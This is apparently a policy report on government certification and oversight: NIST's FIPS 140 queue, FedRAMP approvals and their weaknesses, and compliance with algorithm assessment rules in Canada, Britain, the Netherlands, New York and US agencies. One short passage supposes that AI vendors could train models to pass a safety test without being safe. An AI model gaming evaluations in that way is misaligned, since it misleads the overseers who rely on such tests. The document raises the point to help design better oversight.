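Much of that time is spent waiting for NIST. It began accepting modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022 but had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded by offering interim certificates to modules already in the queue. According to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation*, NIST reviewed these modules less rigorously and made the certificates valid for two years instead of the usual five.

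Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, reported that the interim certificates hadn't shortened the wait much. He estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme and described it as "growing program – shrinking resources". NIST planned to give some simpler modules a narrower review, and aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

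It missed the second target. Lawlor's slides give the first figure below, and the other three come from snapshots of NIST's public list by sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026):

| Date | Modules in process at NIST |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 |
| 28 June 2026 | 295 |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 |

The queue shrank by about a quarter in six weeks that summer, but it was still nearly as long as it had been the previous September. The counts don't show how many of the modules that left the queue had received a certificate and how many left without one. Laboratories were testing another 234 modules in July, according to FedRAMP (2026), so more work was coming to NIST.

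The delay mattered because every certificate under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, was due to move to "historical" status on 21 September 2026. FedRAMP gave cloud providers three options: switch to a module that already had a new certificate, keep the old module, or move early to one still waiting for approval. It told them to record either of the last two as an open vulnerability, so a provider could have one on record only because NIST hadn't finished reviewing a report.

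### When the safer product has no certificate

A certificate covers the version the laboratory tested. If somebody finds a flaw, the vendor can often fix the code within days, but the corrected version may wait a long time for validation. Until then, the agency has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a corrected one without a certificate.

FedRAMP's January 2025 policy generally favors patched software over validated software with known flaws, although a provider may keep the validated version if it has addressed the risk another way (FedRAMP, 2025). Providers that choose continual updates must show that each major version goes to NIST for validation within six months of its release. The 2026 rules also let providers use updates of validated modules. On 5 October 2026, FedRAMP clarified in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) that this doesn't cover new algorithms in an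 update, because they haven't been validated.

Certificates can also lapse when the product hasn't changed. On 1 July 2022, NIST moved many modules to historical status because it had changed its requirements for how two parties agree on a secret key. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) notes that NIST had announced the change in 2017 and published the new requirements in April 2018, so vendors had more than four years to prepare.

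Hundreds of modules have gone through the scheme, so it has clearly changed what vendors do. Its effect on security is harder to judge. The number of certificates doesn't measure how many serious flaws the laboratories found, or how many agencies were slower to install a fix because it lacked a certificate.

### Cloud services and FedRAMP

OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share a security review of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. On the traditional route, the vendor hires an accredited assessor to test the service's protections. An agency that wants the service sponsors it, reviews the evidence and grants an authority to operate. FedRAMP's office then does a final review. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each still decides for itself whether to authorize the service.

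Sharing approvals between agencies has worked to some extent. By April 2023, FedRAMP had approved 300 cloud services, and the 24 largest agencies had used those approvals 1,478 times, or about five times per service, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

Getting approved was expensive. Eight vendors told GAO that it cost them an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million, and agencies estimated that sponsoring a service cost them $12,000 to $706,000. These ranges are wide partly because respondents counted different costs. One vendor's figure of $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million included its own staff and the cost of rebuilding its systems. Some vendors also had trouble finding an agency willing to sponsor them.

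OMB requires agencies to use FedRAMP, but for years it did little to check that they did. In 2019, GAO found that 15 of 24 agencies sometimes used cloud services without FedRAMP approval, including one that used 90 of them. Nine agencies reported using unapproved services in late 2022. In July 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a vendor can win a contract without already being certified, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026). This helps newcomers compete, but the agency may commit to a service before the review is finished.

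Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data, shows how much that can weaken a review. ProPublica reconstructed its history from internal records and interviews. The Justice Department approved the product in early 2020 and began using it, and FedRAMP's office began its own review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and still didn't have the diagrams, so FedRAMP ended the process.

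A new team restarted the review in 2024. It finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because several agencies already depended on it. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams FedRAMP wanted.

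The case also bears on the conflict of interest when a vendor pays its tester. Microsoft hired two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos. A former reviewer said both had told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns they were unwilling to put in a report. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully check, and GSA, which runs FedRAMP, says assessors should state such problems in their formal findings.

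### The 2025 and 2026 redesign

In March 2025, GSA announced a new route called FedRAMP 20x. Vendors report measurements called Key Security Indicators, many collected automatically, instead of relying on long written descriptions of their security. Four classes, A to D, replace the old low, moderate and high levels. Vendors must also update their evidence automatically as their systems change, according to FedScoop. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and the old route closes to new applicants that June.

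FedRAMP approvals rose from 49 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to MeriTalk (2025), to 144 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FedRAMP. GSA estimated that an approval now took about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). That estimate probably leaves out the months a vendor spends preparing.

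The new route accounted for only about 12 of the 144 approvals, so it can't explain most of the increase. More staff can't explain it either, because FedRAMP's $22 million budget was cut in half in January 2025 and its workforce fell from 80 to 28, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

This may be partly because the office now takes on less. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Former employees called the programme little more than a rubber stamp. GSA disagrees and says oversight is stronger than before. But many agencies lack the staff to study that information, so the decisions FedRAMP leaves to them may get very little scrutiny.

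In August 2025, AI companies got a priority route to FedRAMP approval for chatbots and similar services that federal workers would use routinely. GSA (2025) required each service to be in demand within government, be on GSA's purchasing schedule and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to the priority list on 2 September. According to FedRAMP (2026), a record-long government shutdown then delayed the second pilot, which was open to these services, and its first approvals came on 6 March 2026.

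By November 2026, ChatGPT had a pilot certificate in Class C, roughly the old moderate level, and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the first company with a full Class C certificate under the new FedRAMP 20x rules. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process.

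These certificates concern the security of the cloud service, so an agency can't treat Perplexity's certificate as evidence that the search engine's answers are correct.

### Requirements create demand, if there is something to measure

Vendors spend $200,000 validating an encryption module because federal buyers can't use modules without a certificate. Governments could create a similar market for AI testing by refusing to buy untested systems. The face recognition tests show that a free, respected ranking can also attract hundreds of developers, though the public pays for it.

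Both schemes can compare results with a right answer, which a test of AI safety lacks. An encryption algorithm should always produce one particular output from a given input and key, and two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Researchers haven't agreed on a comparable measure of whether a language model is safe. If governments made a safety certificate compulsory now, vendors would have a strong incentive to train their models to pass a test that might not measure safety. A compulsory test of a specific task, such as recognising appeals, would avoid this problem.

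The requirement also has to apply before the agency depends on the system. FedRAMP had little power to refuse GCC High once several departments were using it. AI tools often reach agencies as free accounts or software updates, so agencies could come to depend on them without anyone having signed a contract. An agency could allow a short trial on unimportant work, with access ending on a set date unless the system has passed.

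### A short queue can mean less checking

The encryption programme supports the prediction that queues grow when the number of products rises and the number of reviewers doesn't. But FedRAMP's backlog disappeared while it was losing most of its staff. NIST also used interim certificates to move modules through the queue faster, by reviewing each one less thoroughly.

A shrinking queue could therefore mislead a government that opened an AI testing office. The government should also publish how many systems fail, and have someone else retest a random sample of those that pass. If the retests found more faults as the queue shortened, the office would probably be checking too little.

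Long waits would do more damage in AI than in encryption. Validating an encryption module takes 18 months at the low end of the range, and a vendor that replaces its model every six months would replace it three times in that period. Public testers have already assessed some open-weight models within weeks of release, but they chose only a handful, whereas a compulsory scheme would have to accept every product vendors submitted.

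### What happens after an update

FedRAMP can accept an updated encryption module without a certificate partly because updates often don't change the tested functions, so a reviewer can learn quite a lot about the new version from the old one. NIST also offers automated tests of the encryption algorithms, which a vendor can run on every release.

That inference is much weaker for a language model. New weights can change any answer, including answers unrelated to the reason for the update, and no reviewer can read the weights to see what changed. An agency that copied FedRAMP's policy on updates would therefore also have to repeat its acceptance test on each new version.

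Automatic reporting of the kind FedRAMP now requires could promptly tell an agency that a model had changed. But the report would still come from the vendor, and someone would have to read it. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). Agencies that have trouble monitoring a cloud service's security are unlikely to find it easier to monitor changes in a model's behavior.

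AI certificates will also become outdated as testing methods improve, even if the model stays the same. NIST gave encryption vendors more than four years' notice of its new requirements, which is longer than most AI models stay on sale. An AI certificate would need to expire much sooner, perhaps after six months.

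## Do rules that require assessment of algorithms get followed?

Several governments have ordered public bodies to assess their algorithms or tell the public about them. Under most of these rules, the public body itself decides whether its system is covered. For example, a benefits office that uses an algorithm to sort letters may decide that sorting is a clerical task and never do an assessment.

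This makes compliance hard to measure. Outsiders can count the assessments that departments publish, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many were required.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has one of the oldest rules requiring assessment of algorithms. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it starts using an automated decision system. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

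The assessment is a scored questionnaire. Questions about risk produce a raw impact score, and questions about safeguards produce a mitigation score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its raw score reduced by 15%. The final percentage puts the system in one of four impact levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level determines which safeguards the directive requires.

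The discount can change the level of a system whose score is near a boundary. A system with a raw score of 55% belongs in the third level, but with enough mitigation points it drops to the second and faces lighter requirements. Since the department answers the questions itself, an official who is too optimistic about the safeguards can make the requirements lighter than they should be, as in Australia's draft form.

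The directive applies only to systems that departments use in administrative decisions and have built, bought or significantly changed since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An older system can therefore go unassessed if departments have not significantly changed it since then.

Some departments comply. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, names the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among those that have assessed systems. But the assessments published on the portal don't show which departments skipped the questionnaire.

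The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own reviews have focused on fixing the rule. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the problems. In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication and that the directive cover more organisations (*Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*).

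### Britain's register

British central government departments have to fill in a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to disclose how and why they use each algorithmic tool. The government announced this requirement in February 2024.

The National Audit Office reported in March 2024 that only eight of 32 organisations in its survey always or usually complied with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and that the ATRS register held seven records, according to Computer Weekly. A House of Lords committee had complained that, without a central list of government AI tools, it was "virtually impossible to find out where and how they are being used". Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) quoted the committee and asked the government to put the standard into law.

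The register then grew quickly:

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | More than 70 |
| After the end of 2025 | 125 |

The May figure comes from Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and the July one from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The last is in the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The charity Glitch notes in *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* that the Public Accounts Committee had also called for better compliance.

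The government pledged to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025, and it reports that it did. But the pledge relied on departments to identify their own tools, and it left out the public bodies attached to them. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions, for example where disclosure would harm law enforcement or help people game the system. The 125 records are a real improvement on seven, but nobody outside government can tell how many are missing. As with Australia's form, a record can also repeat a vendor's claims unchecked.

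### The Dutch count

The Dutch government introduced a public register of algorithms after a scandal in which officials, relying partly on algorithms, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the government's spending and performance, inspected nine algorithms that agencies were using. Three met all its basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks and poor control over how the algorithm performed. The court concludes in *Documents*, its list of reports, that agencies can use algorithms responsibly but don't always do so.

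Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 replied, according to the Dutch text of the report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They named 433 systems. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that only 5% of the systems were in the public register and that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

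About 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were registered. Registration was not yet a legal duty, 167 of the systems were experiments, and only 120 were in regular use. But even if every registered system was one of those 120, about 98 systems in regular use were unregistered.

The court also found that organisations had an incentive to rate their systems as low risk, since the EU's AI Act places most of its requirements on high-risk systems. "There is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky," its spokesman Ewout Irrgang told a broadcaster, according to DutchNews (2024). In the court's slides (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), one organisation said it had labelled its simpler systems "minimal" risk without formally classifying them, and expected to have to change some labels once it did.

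### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 mainly binds private employers, so it provides little direct evidence of how governments treat their own algorithms. It is still informative because, unlike the Canadian, British and Dutch schemes, it has an enforcement agency and fines, and because two separate outside groups have checked whether employers obey it.

New York City's law covers software that screens or scores candidates for jobs and promotions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer can't use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

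Few audits appeared. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that by that September, searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up audit results from five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students then searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

Eighteen out of 391 is 4.6%, but that isn't a compliance rate, because an employer that uses no screening software has nothing to publish, and one that uses it can decide its tool falls outside the definition. If only 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, compliance would be 90%, and if half of them did, it would be about 9%. The students' search can't distinguish between these cases, which is the reason for the study's title.

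In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, checked the city department's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases that it had missed, according to a summary in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These don't give a rate of non-compliance either, because they are only possible violations and one company could account for several. They do suggest that an employer who broke the law had little reason to expect a fine.

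The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had also done little to look for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

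The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own AI. In September 2026, state auditors criticised it for relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list was its longest yet, but that doesn't address its reliance on self-reporting.

### The American deadline

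The US government set the strictest condition of the five. OMB's memo M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to stop using any high-impact AI that lacked its minimum safeguards, such as testing before use and a way to appeal. Agencies had some practice, because the Biden administration's 2024 rules were similar. Under those rules, 206 uses received extensions of up to a year, according to ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

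OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list their AI uses every year and report any waivers. In the 2025 lists, 41 agencies reported about 3,600 uses and classed 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses, including tools that summarise clinical data and a voice bot for its call centre, according to Government Executive (2026).

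Shortly before the deadline, the lists were still missing much of the required information. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of it. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a little-known website's tally of OMB's data, found that the entry for each safeguard was blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. Only 16 uses had an established way to appeal.

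The 71% makes agencies look worse than they were, because it includes systems that were not yet in operation and because a blank box doesn't prove that nobody did the work. VA probably accounts for about two-thirds of the blanks, since it added its safeguard sections only in an April update.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The answers, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely:

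| Agency | Response to the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, and said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 uses in operation, and withdrew or retired four others |
| State | Retired one use, and gave no established appeal process for the other two |
| NASA | Had not finished an independent review of its only high-impact use |
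| Energy | Relabelled two uses in operation as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use, and had not met every requirement for another |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation | Neither updated their lists nor replied |

VA's response is the best evidence that the deadline had some effect, although it rests on VA's own account. Nobody has published a government-wide total of the uses that agencies stopped. Few cases are confirmed, and an agency may retire a tool for reasons unrelated to the rule.

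Waivers were even rarer. FedScoop described only one, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

### Homeland Security's late update

Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using the AI tool Mobile Fortify in the field before completing an impact assessment, FedScoop reported. The Department of Homeland Security tool lets agents photograph people who have little power to object and search for matching faces.

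DHS updated its list in July, three months late. It filled in most of the missing safeguards, but some other changes had the opposite effect, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the pilot stage. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that "the file gets thinner" when DHS decides a system is less risky.

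ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond. ICE did not publicly explain why, so it is unclear whether the rule was the reason.

Outside reviewers have disagreed about whether DHS's AI inventory meets the requirements. GAO found in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even minimal standards. The reviewers may disagree partly because they differ on what counts as an answer. ICE had written "in-progress" in every safeguard box for its licence-plate reader, which completes the form but gives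 almost no information about the safeguards.

### Could the numbers be low because few systems qualify?

Agencies can reasonably defend some of these figures, and they don't appear to be evading the rules wholesale. Most of NASA's 425 listed uses are research, so it's plausible that only one is high-impact. The Department of Energy's two relabelled uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that seldom decides anything by itself. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of lists and found that 85% of those with the older high-risk label had kept an equivalent one.

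Other cases are harder to defend. Brookings also found that agencies downgraded 32 uses, nine of them law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

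The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies wide discretion over which systems count as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that most such systems inform a person who then decides, so it can be hard to say whether the system or the person is the principal basis. She would ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. By that test, the letter-sorting model would probably be covered. In August 2026, the federal personnel office took a narrower view, advising that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

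The best evidence against the defence comes from inspectors who looked beyond the lists. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had declared no high-impact uses. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, found an unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA's managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

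At the IRS, an inspector general examined five AI uses and found testing documents for only one. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the IRS promised to finish impact assessments for its high-impact systems in operation by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The public could not have found most of this from the IRS's list of AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 65 of the agency's 126 active uses in June 2025 were exempt from publication.

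### Inspectors, penalties and public lists

| Rule | Outside inspector | Penalty | Public list | Best available measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The Secretariat reviews the rule | No fixed fine | Published assessments | No rate, because skipped assessments are invisible |
| Dutch register | Court of Audit | None at the time of the count | Yes | 5% of 433 systems registered in 2024 |
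| Britain's ATRS | National Audit Office and Parliament | No fine | Yes | From 7 records to 125 in about two years |
| New York's Local Law 144 | City department, checked by the State Comptroller | Fines | No central list | Audits from 18 of 391 employers |
| US minimum safeguards | GAO and inspectors general | Agency must stop the use | Yes, with exemptions | Over 85% of uses in operation lacked some information before the deadline |

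Compliance with the five rules was measured in five different ways, so comparing them can't establish what causes it, but the results suggest that a penalty alone isn't enough. New York has the only fixed fines, yet employers there published few audits and the city hardly looked for violations. The American order to stop using non-compliant systems was nominally harsher, but each agency had to apply it to itself, and some changed a label instead of stopping.

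Britain made the clearest progress, without any fines. Its pledge covered a fixed set of tools and had a deadline, and auditors and MPs had been publicly counting the records. Other governments could easily copy this by listing every tool their departments know about, including those the departments consider exempt, and setting a deadline for assessing them.

Public lists also help outsiders catch changes. Reporters compared the January and July versions of the DHS list and noticed that DHS had deleted safeguards. Governments should keep old versions online and require a written reason for every downgrade. This is a reasonable demand, since DHS gave a reason for one of its downgrades, that of a visa database.

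Audit offices can go beyond a list of declared systems by asking about undeclared ones, as the Netherlands Court of Audit did with 70 organisations, and by examining the systems themselves, as it did with nine algorithms. Examining a system takes far more work than asking about it, but it is the only way of the two to test whether a reassuring assessment is true. An audit office with little money could start with the systems that agencies have ruled out. If agencies had wrongly excluded 11 of the 110 American uses they first presumed to be high-impact, a random check of 29 would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

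Agencies don't always fix the faults that auditors find. GAO reported that 15 of 20 agencies' lists for the 2022 fiscal year were incomplete or inaccurate, and there were still large gaps in 2026. Auditors can usually only recommend changes and check later whether agencies made them. SBA agreed to all six of its inspector general's recommendations, and the inspector general will close them only after seeing evidence that the agency has carried them out.
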